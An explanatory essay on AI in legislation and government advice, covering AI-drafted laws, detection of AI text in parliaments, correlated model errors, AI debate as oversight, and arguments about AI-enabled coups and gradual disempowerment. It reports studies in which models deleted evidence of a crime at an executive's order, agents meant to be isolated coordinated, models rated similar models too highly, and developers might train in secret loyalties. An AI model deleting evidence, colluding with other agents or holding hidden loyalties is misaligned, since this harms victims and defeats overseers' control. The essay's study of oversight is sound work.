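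## Laws and regulations drafted with AI

Wording that an AI model drafts into a law stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a minister can forget a chatbot's advice. The first cases were little more than demonstrations. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California congressman, had ChatGPT write a nonbinding resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI, and called it the first federal legislation written by an AI, according to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

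Later that year the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance that did have legal effect. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. By his account, the draft added terms he hadn't thought of, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. He introduced the draft but didn't tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until they had passed it unanimously and it had become law.

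### Notes, sorting and checks

Most parliaments that use AI have started with tasks other than drafting. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments and spot attempts at filibustering, Stokel-Walker reports, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a programme called Ulysses that classifies legislative material. Grouping helps a committee facing thousands of amendments, but if the software treats two amendments as duplicates when one contains an extra exception, members may never discuss the exception.

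New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has tested using AI to write first drafts of explanatory notes, which describe a bill clause by clause for members of parliament. Such notes often give reasons for the clauses too, and a model can write a convincing reason without any information about the real one.

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the most likely official memorandum justifying each. An AI judge compared the results with the real memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged just over 4.6 for overall closeness, and three from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on routine changes, such as those carrying out EU directives, and worst on proposals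 from domestic politics, such as one to earmark money for a particular religious institution. For these political proposals, they gave plausible reasons drawn from general templates.

Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the OpenAI models overall but was less accurate on facts, inventing article numbers and dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a legislative aide who sees the right arguments in the right format has little reason to check the details. The study is small. Its judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to favour longer answers. A memorandum records only the reasons legislators gave in public, so a high score can't show that a model would have weighed the question as they did.

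### Rules and clauses

Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator with no paid staff, told McQue that she uses AI for research and to suggest revisions to draft bills. When she asked how other states protect the data they hold, the AI pointed her to a California law. After also consulting a campaign group, she introduced a bill based on that law. A lobby's model bill can shape a busy legislator's agenda in the same way, although nobody was paying to promote the California law.

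In Virginia, AI influences which existing rules officials reconsider. In July 2025 the governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, to look for regulations and guidance they could streamline. He wanted to cut regulation by a third. *AI-Generated Law* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that an Ohio official claimed a similar exercise had removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary rules. Word counts are a poor measure of what changed, because deleting just four words, such as "unless the tenant objects", can significantly change a rule.

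The US transport department plans to use Google's Gemini to draft text supporting new rules, Stokel-Walker reports, citing ProPublica. American agencies must explain their rules, and courts can strike down a rule that an agency hasn't properly justified. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that careless use of AI could expose rules to legal challenges. AI may also make weak rules easier to defend. If officials choose a rule first and then ask Gemini to justify it, a court may read a fluent explanation that played no part in the decision.

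In Britain, an official told Dunn that text written by a language model had made its way into an act of parliament, and that officials had decided not to publicise this. The official didn't name the act, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the model wrote. In a written answer in May 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) said officials most commonly used AI to check and critique drafts of legislation, and that a "lead human drafter" remained responsible for each draft. This doesn't contradict the official's account.

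The United Arab Emirates wants AI to propose changes to the law as well as draft them. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and public services so that an AI system can track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government said it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

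### Kazakhstan's bill on children's safety

In November 2026 Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, announced a bill on children's digital safety that deputies had prepared with an AI platform called AI-Quryltai. The platform first assessed the problem for the drafters, using citizens' complaints, concerns raised by parents and experts, risk assessments and foreign practice, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. A legal model with a database of more than 800,000 legal acts then helped write the text, resulting in more than 120 amendments.

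The bill would require apps and games to carry labels and pass a check, and a filter would keep children from seeing any that did not. Kazpravda.kz's *В Казахстане изменили правила для онлайн-игр и маркетплейсов* reports that it would also create photo identity cards for children. According to Profit.kz's *Председателю МПС Милтону Дику презентовали платформу AI-Quryltai*, the bill would also give people the right at 18 to have childhood pictures taken down, ban drawing minors into dangerous online challenges, and set rules for beauty contests.

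People chose the subject, since the deputies had drafted three bills to carry out a policy on children that the government adopted on the president's instructions, according to BAQ.KZ's *Қазақстанда жасанды интеллект көмегімен алғаш рет заң жобасы әзірленді*. It is less clear whether the deputies or the AI wrote the first draft. Dinara Zakiyeva, the deputy speaker, said the platform had helped to develop the protective measures, including the filter. But Qazinform also reports that the model "broadened and completed" the proposed changes, which suggests that the deputies had given it some proposals to start from.

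Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, said that AI does not determine the content of public policy. She said the deputies had reviewed and refined everything the platform proposed, with help from lawyers and security experts. Neither she nor Zakiyeva gave an example of an amendment that the deputies had rejected, added or reversed, so it is unclear from their accounts how much the deputies changed.

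The filter in this draft hides every app that nobody has checked, including harmless ones whose makers never apply for a check. A different draft might have left apps visible until an inspector found a fault, but deputies who start from this one are likely to argue about what the labels should say rather than whether to hide unchecked apps.

The bill has gone to the government for review, but the deputies can still change it because a parliamentary working group will then continue work on it. The platform is still in pilot testing, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. Parliament's records are used to refine the platform's tools. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may push legislators to conform to past practice. Training on one parliament's records could strengthen that effect.

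### How much of the text AI writes

The Economist searched for undisclosed AI writing by politicians using Pangram, a program trained to recognise it. It found that AI had drafted about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from near zero in 2024. More than half of MPs hardly used AI for speeches, while a few used it for most of theirs. Speeches by ministers and party leaders rarely seemed to be AI-written.

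Pangram claims to flag only one human text in 24,000 by mistake. The Economist found some support for this, since the program flagged almost no speeches from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers at the University of Chicago also found almost no false alarms on longer texts. These figures don't show how often the program misses AI text, especially after someone has edited it, so the real share of AI text could be higher than the program reports. The program flagged a quarter of one MP's speeches, but he denied using AI at work, and its result alone can't settle that dispute.

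The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten found AI-generated text in 112 of 325 parliamentary proposals from the past year, according to Rognsvåg (2026), in *Aftenposten: SV vil begrense KI, men bruker det mest*. If the detector wrongly flagged one human text in a hundred, only about three of the 112 would be false positives. SV, a left-wing party that wants to restrict AI, used it most. In November, Dagen's *KI-detektor* (2026) reported that the detector Pangram had rated ministers' answers to parliament as entirely AI-generated, along with many of the questions. AI may therefore be writing both sides of an exchange meant to hold ministers to account.

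Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Edinburgh Napier University built their own detectors and ran them on 13,565 Swedish motions and 4,209 British parliamentary texts, as Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor* describes. None of the texts they flagged mentioned AI. The results depend heavily on what the researchers counted:

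| Texts | What the detector flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British debates, The Economist | Words | About 10% |
| British texts, 2026, Chalmers and Edinburgh Napier | At least one paragraph | About 15% |
| British texts, 2026, Chalmers and Edinburgh Napier | The text as a whole | 2.1% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26, Chalmers and Edinburgh Napier | At least one paragraph | 9.4% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26, Chalmers and Edinburgh Napier | The text as a whole | 6.5% |
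| Norwegian proposals, Aftenposten | Any AI text | 34% |

LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* gives a figure of around 5 per cent for Britain from the same study, because that figure averages over texts going back to 2021. The paragraph figures are also probably too high. The detector flagged about 3.5 per cent of British texts from 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, so most of those were probably false alarms. If the same share of the 2026 texts were false alarms, the true figure would be closer to 12 per cent than 15.

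An AI-text detector analyses wording, so it can't show who chose the policy. Mirell Høyer-Berntsen, an SV politician, told Aftenposten that she used AI to arrange information based on her party's existing policy and the message it wanted. A detector would flag her text but miss a proposal that another member wrote in her own words after asking a chatbot what to propose, although the chatbot would have had far more influence over that member.

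### What checking costs

European Parliament officials report a surge of AI-written amendments, some citing laws that don't exist, according to AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026). One member asked ChatGPT for legal advice and got a wrong answer. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, said its lawyers needed two days to prove the answer wrong.

Suppose a lawyer needs two days to disprove each wrong answer. A team of ten lawyers, each working 220 days a year, could disprove 1,100 a year. The European Parliament has 720 members. If each spent a few minutes a year sending in two wrong answers, the team would receive 1,440 and fall behind even if it did no other work.

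The person who saves time with an AI draft is often not the one who has to check it. Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* relays accounts given to Politico that lawyers in the US House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel often spend longer repairing AI-written bills than they would need to write them from scratch. Suppose an aide used to spend an hour on notes, from which a lawyer drafted a bill in ten hours. If the aide now spends five minutes getting an AI draft and the lawyer spends 12 hours repairing it, the bill takes over an hour more work in total. The aide still saves 55 minutes, and so has good reason to keep using AI.

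Requests to the House office rose by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Its head did not say how much of the increase was due to AI. With the same number of lawyers, the office would have had about 42 per cent less time for each request. Lawyers short of time will probably do the quickest checks first. They can find out in minutes whether a cited law exists, but it takes longer to notice that a definition of "state" leaves out Washington, D.C. and tribal nations, an example from a former head of the office.

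Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, has warned members that drafting an amendment with AI can't replace discussion with a colleague, and that elected members remain responsible for what they vote on. Chiocchetti is preparing guidelines that tell users to disclose AI use, keep sensitive material out of public tools and verify everything before sharing it. The last rule would return the work of checking to the person who asked for the draft. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but members don't have to for speeches or amendments, and TechCentral.ie reports that requiring them to do so may take a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure. The Parliament is also building its own AI platform, which will protect confidential drafts but won't ensure that the answers are correct.

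Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose that policymakers disclose more as a model's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. This rule would cover a legislator who asks a chatbot what to propose. No detector would catch her, so the rule would depend on her honesty.

AI can also reduce the work of checking legislation when its claims are easy to verify. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a flaw in tax legislation. The flaw was letting online casinos avoid about €2 million in tax a month. Once the tool had identified the passage, a lawyer could confirm the mistake by reading it.

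It is much harder to verify that a law has no conflicts than to verify a conflict someone has pointed out. In December 2026 the speaker of Kazakhstan's parliament said its AI system had checked 318 laws against the country's new constitution and identified the changes needed, according to BAQ.KZ's *ИИ в законотворчестве*. At two days a law, one lawyer would need nearly three years to repeat the work. Deputies could instead have lawyers read a random sample of 30 laws in which the system found no conflict, which would take 60 working days. If the system had missed a conflict in one in ten of the laws it cleared, the lawyers would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

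## Whether AI advisers would check one another

A parliament could ask a second AI system to check the first one's work instead of paying lawyers to do it, and a minister could do the same with the advice she receives. Rival officials are useful to her because each may tell her what the other left out. Several AI advisers would probably be much cheaper than several departments, but how far they would protect her depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes.

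### What 32 advisers are worth

Suppose several advisers each estimate the grant that a village needs for its flood wall. None of them leans high or low on average, and their errors have the same variance (the average squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the minister averages n estimates, the variance of that average, as a fraction of a single adviser's, is

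ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Adding advisers shrinks the second term but never the first. Dividing 1 by the whole expression gives the number of independent advisers who would do equally well:

| Correlation of errors | 2 advisers | 8 advisers | 32 advisers | Unlimited advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The Emirati cabinet's system has 32 assistants, which specialise and may seldom judge the same question. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 are illustrative and were not measured in that system.

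If one adviser's estimate is typically £100,000 out, the average of 32 independent advisers' estimates is about £18,000 out. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is £47,000 out, and at 0.6 it is £78,000 out. Two advisers with a correlation of 0.2 give a slightly more accurate average than 32 with a correlation of 0.6, so a minister gains more from adding one adviser who makes different mistakes than from adding thirty similar ones. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the advisers share, so if they all estimate £50,000 too high, the average is £50,000 too high.

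### How alike the models' mistakes are

Copies of one model make nearly the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 questions that call for an estimate to 15 small open models, many times each. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, which makes 30 copies worth 1.1 independent advisers. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent, because averaging removes the small random variation between answers but not the error they share.

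Answers from different models correlated at 0.59. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy made errors 6.6 per cent smaller than teams of copies of those models, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. When copies read one another's answers and revised their own, three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93 per cent but left their shared error almost unchanged. A minister would see such advisers come to agree, although their answers had become little more accurate.

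Larger models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

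Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, since two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, the most capable second adviser a government can buy may also be among the most likely to miss what the first one missed.

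AI models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba rated a small model from the same family 71 per cent correct and a bigger model from Meta 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41 per cent and Meta's 51. Across nine judges, similarity went with higher marks even after allowing for accuracy, although this correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused them. An AI reviewer may therefore approve a draft partly because it contains errors the reviewer would have made.

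Two later studies measured correlations on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The last column applies the formula to each correlation:

| Task | Advisers | Correlation | What 32 would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
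| Estimating quantities | Different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Questions about images | Models from one family | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Questions about images | Models from different families | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Forecasting | People | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 8 |

The last row is a typical range for people, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* takes from earlier research. Those people answered different questions from the models, and an event that surprises everybody raises the correlation for people as well as for models. The gap between people and models could therefore be smaller than it looks, and a fair test would give both the same questions.

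A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so when a lone model disagrees with the rest, a minister would do better to consult a lawyer than to accept the majority's answer.

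Advisers that judge alike can also cause an option to be rejected everywhere. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, almost every applicant would have got at least one. Proposals competing for a place on ministers' shortlists could likewise be rejected everywhere if every department screens them with a similar model.

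AI advisers from different developers can still make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. A second check helped most when one model tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one, though the study compared only six arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from software that mixing models reduces shared failures, but improves reliability by less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and again whenever a supplier updates a model.

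### Opposed models before a weaker judge

A government can instruct two AI models to argue for different answers. In AI debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems do this, and a person or weaker model decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among participants who heard from a single AI adviser. This is encouraging, but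 the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups also seem to have had only about 90 and 80 people, too few to show reliably that one ended up more accurate than the other.

Combining the votes of several human judges, with more weight for confident votes, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

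Debate was less reliable when another AI model was the judge. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the panels mixed models, but did not improve it when all seven judges were copies of one model. In the panels of copies, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

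Earlier experiments may have overstated the benefit of debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they found that judges did worse with a single adviser than with debate when researchers assigned the single adviser the wrong answer half the time. An adviser who believes its own recommendation would be wrong less often. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead had a strong model defend its own answers to programming problems or logic puzzles. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right, with or without hearing from a critic that could agree or object.

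The critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less of the work once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A minister could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique, provided she or her staff test its claims. Claims about a computer program are easier to test than claims about a forecast of farm incomes.

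The method may also weaken as advisers improve. In a 2025 study cited by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues compared ways of supervising AI systems in four games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

Two AI models debating in front of a minister can only bring out facts that at least one of them knows. If both learned from the same documents and neither has seen an engineer's letter about a faulty valve, the minister won't learn about the valve from their debate. Whoever frames the question and picks the two answers to be debated also keeps control of the agenda.

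### Models that refuse or report

Human officials sometimes refuse an order or warn someone outside their organisation. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested whether AI systems would do the same. He told 16 models to monitor messages at an invented company, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive in the basement and was now bleeding there. The chief executive then told the model to delete the employee's messages.

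In 160 runs, ten for each model, the models deleted evidence 105 times, declined without seeking help 39 times and tried to get help 16 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten of its runs, while the later GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten, so a model's willingness to refuse can change completely between versions. The test used a single invented scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test.

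Even one model may respond differently from run to run. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model working on an email to investors found that its company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. Sometimes the model added its concerns to the email, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it improved the email without raising them. A manager who gets a refusal could run the model again until it complies. Each new run may have no record of the earlier request, whereas a human official who had refused would remember it.

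In experiments by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), people gave more dishonest instructions to AI agents than to human ones, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, participants told a human or an AI agent how far to put profit before accuracy when reporting dice rolls, at the expense of a charity. Delegating to AI did the charity more harm. The researchers then let human observers pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the participant's gain in favour of the charity and fully offset the extra harm. But the observers could see every instruction and their complaints took effect automatically, which is seldom true for an official who complains about a minister.

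*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give the systems they use internally a channel for reporting misconduct, because those systems may see evidence that staff no longer see. It acknowledges that false reports could obscure real ones and that a company could sabotage the channel. It also quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes whistleblowing by the model as unintended and advises against giving such models both powerful tools and files that suggest serious wrongdoing. A government that followed this advice would keep an AI adviser with powerful tools away from the files that an honest official might leak.

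### Replacing the people who can say no

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, argues that replacing staff with AI would remove a check on rulers. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse or leak. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could do this work instead, and their owners could make them loyal to one leader. The paper also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could get exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. The argument concerns systems more capable than those now advising cabinets.

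If an illegal order needs the help of ten officials, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or leaking, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. If ten copies of one model replace them and all respond alike, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Responding alike can also make the check stronger, because ten copies of a model that always refuses would block the order. The ruler would then have to change the model, which may be easier than finding ten new officials.

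Logging an AI adviser's work and replaying its requests can't replace a leaker such as Ellsberg. A person outside the ruler's control must still hold a copy of the log, have the right to publish it and be willing to bear the consequences. However, one auditor with the complete record might replace many officials who each saw a small part.

A government can also instruct a model to object to every proposal. The model has no promotion to lose and can't befriend the head of the water department. But whoever writes its instructions can tell it to stop, and there would be no resignation for newspapers to report. Officials risk their careers when they dissent, and although that risk discourages them, it also shows others that they are sincere. In *Uh-Oh*, Radical Compliance asks whether deleting an AI agent or altering its code would count as retaliation for a report.

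AI advisers from rival companies come closest to having the separate careers that let a Treasury official criticise the water department, because each company gains if its competitor's advice turns out to be wrong. But the measured correlations between models' errors limit how often a company will notice a competitor's mistake, and both companies may want to please the same customer. Parliament or the national auditor could hire the second company, so that it had a different customer to please, but the company would also need access to the department's files. Keeping AI advisers separate may also be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated in a real incident.

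An AI adviser can also have something like an official's outside loyalty, because its developer may train it to refuse to take part in crimes whatever its user wants. That training restrains a ruler only while the developer resists pressure to remove it, and the developer could also train in a loyalty that the government doesn't know about. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a ruler who takes power through AI must trust it and can't easily use people to control it. Staff who can refuse a ruler's orders can also tell her when her AI advisers are misleading her.

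## The argument that AI advisers would rule behind human officeholders

A ruler who replaces her staff with AI systems keeps every legal power she had before. Several writers have argued that she could still lose control of the decisions made in her name. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans keep the votes, the titles and the signatures.
2. AI systems prepare almost every decision, by gathering the facts, choosing the options and writing the draft.
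3. Checking a prepared decision takes much more effort than approving it.
4. Officeholders therefore approve nearly everything, and real authority moves to the AI systems while the law stays the same.

The fourth step follows because a minister who signs papers unread doesn't control what they contain. She isn't necessarily worse off, though. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with a better adviser checks less and gains from it, as long as the adviser's interests are close to hers. A critic who thinks AI advisers would govern badly must also show that their proposals differ from what a well-informed minister would choose.

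### Algocracy, disempowerment and the chancellor

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gave an early version of the argument. By algocracy he meant government in which algorithms collect, sort and present the information behind decisions, and so limit how far people can take part in or understand those decisions. He excluded machines that seize power for their own ends. In one of his examples, software picks taxpayers for an audit. It might run only when an official asks, or it might run constantly and issue recommendations or even court summonses for officials to carry out. Officials can refuse in both cases but may be unable to second-guess software that relies on factors too complex for anyone to explain.

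Danaher's objection would apply even if the software made good decisions. He thinks a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures as well as its results, and that people should be able to follow and contribute to decisions that bind them. He modelled his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund, in which if we judge governments by results, and some people know better than others how to get good results, we seem bound to give those people power. Danaher replaced those people with algorithms. He concluded that refusing to use the algorithms would be morally undesirable and that making them understandable enough would be hard. Rost notes that Estlund himself rejects the step from knowledge to power, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor may know what a patient should eat without having any right to control the patient's diet.

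Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the concern from officeholders to whole societies. They argue that even small, steady improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. A government needs its citizens' work and taxes, which gives it a reason to look after them. If AI systems did the work, that reason would weaken, and the electorate could lose power even if elections continued.

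*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power too, unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers didn't intend. If the AI were aligned, power would concentrate in a few people rather than in AI systems.

Niu compares parts of an AI system to episodes from Chinese history. According to the historian Sima Qian, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this to training that rewards a model for answers people like, which can teach it to agree with them. Tang emperors relied on eunuchs to carry urgent military papers, and the eunuchs gradually began deciding which papers the emperor saw first. Niu compares them to the software that selects the documents a language model reads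 before it answers, and compares AI-written drafts to the Ming secretaries' slips. These comparisons suggest where an AI system might acquire power, but they can't show that any has done so.

### A quiet public record

Niu also looked for statistical evidence in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration deals with mistakes before the public hears of them, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as its government services move online. Niu took data on failures from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and other public sources, and measured digital administration with a UN index of online services that runs from 0 to 1.

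Within each country, a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident the following year. This estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second test gave a significant result but used only six countries, because the other four had incidents recorded either in every year or in none. Where incidents were recorded, the index did not predict how many there were per head.

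The test also does not match the argument closely. Niu writes about state capacity in general but compared only one measure of it, the index of online services, with the record of failures. The UN publishes the index every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain far fewer separate measurements. The database includes private companies' failures, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, which have little to do with government websites. The data do not show whether ministers or officials used AI to prepare decisions.

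Even a much stronger correlation would have two explanations. Suppose AI systems in a country make 100 serious mistakes a year and one in ten becomes public:

| | Serious mistakes | Share that becomes public | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before services move online | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Afterwards, if the systems make fewer mistakes | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Afterwards, if fewer mistakes come to light | 100 | 5% | 5 |

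Niu accepts that the public record can't distinguish between the explanations in the last two rows, and responds by citing two scandals in highly digitised countries. The algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and families it flagged could hardly clear themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money and left them to prove the demands wrong. Both schemes did harm for years before their governments acknowledged it. So serious harm can be missing from the public record, but two famous scandals can't show how often this happens. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by counting mistakes in a way that doesn't depend on publicity, for example by having auditors re-examine random files.

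### Officials and AI advisers compared

The older evidence in favour of the argument comes from human advisers, so its force depends on how AI advisers differ from them:

| Feature | Officials | AI advisers | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims of their own | Careers, budgets, convictions | No career or budget, but possible slants or unintended goals from training | Weakens it, unless training has produced such goals |
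| Tenure | Often outlast several ministers | A government can replace a model quickly if it has prepared for this | Weakens it, if an alternative exists |
| Speed | Days or weeks for a paper | Minutes | Strengthens it |
| Scale | One person covers a few subjects | One model can serve every ministry | Strengthens it |
| Copying | Each official makes somewhat different mistakes | Copies make nearly the same mistakes | Mostly strengthens it |
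| Testability | Nobody can rerun an official's advice | Staff can repeat a request with one detail changed | Weakens it, if staff run the tests |
| Records | Much advice passes in conversation | Software can log every request, source and draft | Weakens it, if someone independent can read the logs |

The speed of AI drafting makes the third premise more damaging. If officials could send a minister three times as many papers, she would have a third of the time for each, even if every paper were as good as before.

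Using copies of one AI model across government removes the advantage that Weber thought a chief had over any single member of staff. If the same model writes for every ministry, a minister who distrusts one paper can't turn to an official elsewhere who thinks differently. But once her staff find a slant in one ministry's papers, they know to look for it in all the others, whereas finding one official's bias tells them little about a colleague's.

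Niu proposes that an AI system attach to its advice a list of the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each. Officials' files rarely contain this information. An officeholder's staff could use the list to notice if the system regularly dropped engineers' objections. The list would still omit any document the search had missed.

All the features that weaken the argument depend on people who have the ability and the right to use them. Rost argues that people may lose the ability to use any of them if an adviser becomes far more capable than the people it serves. Holding the adviser to account, contesting its decisions and limiting its remit are formally separate checks, but each requires people to understand what the adviser is doing.

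### Power for whoever sets up the adviser

An adviser with no aims of its own gains nothing by misleading a minister. On this view, its influence belongs to whoever designs or configures it, so the fourth step of the argument is wrong about who would rule. Shariff makes this claim about companies, arguing that when they use AI agents, power moves to the people who set the agents' objectives and permissions. Shariff proposes auditing those people but has not yet tested the idea.

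Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a supplier could influence an army's decisions without any right to command it, and even without bad intent. The supplier can build refusals into a model, change its behaviour with an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold information that would explain its answers. Staff may also grow used to a model's limits and stop asking for anything beyond them.

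Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense that became public in March 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on military uses of its model, and the two sides disagreed mainly about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk. A company with no formal authority had limited how the military could use a tool that the military had come to rely on. But the department knew about the restrictions and could fight them openly, which it could not have done with a slant it hadn't noticed.

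Wei and Shu recommend that the state own the software around the models, including the logs, the rules for human approval and the means of switching to another supplier. Their conceptual design would shift some influence to the officials who run that software. An AI adviser could strengthen the minister against her department if her own staff ran the software, but she would be in much the same position as before if the department ran it.

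The designer may not gain everything the minister loses, because developers don't choose every habit a model acquires in training. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a summary leaves out an engineer's warning about a valve, the minister may approve a dam she would otherwise have refused, although neither the supplier nor her officials wanted that result. The paper also distinguishes levels of control, so a minister might lose control of the wording of clauses and still decide whether to build dams.

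### Cheaper checking and slow adoption

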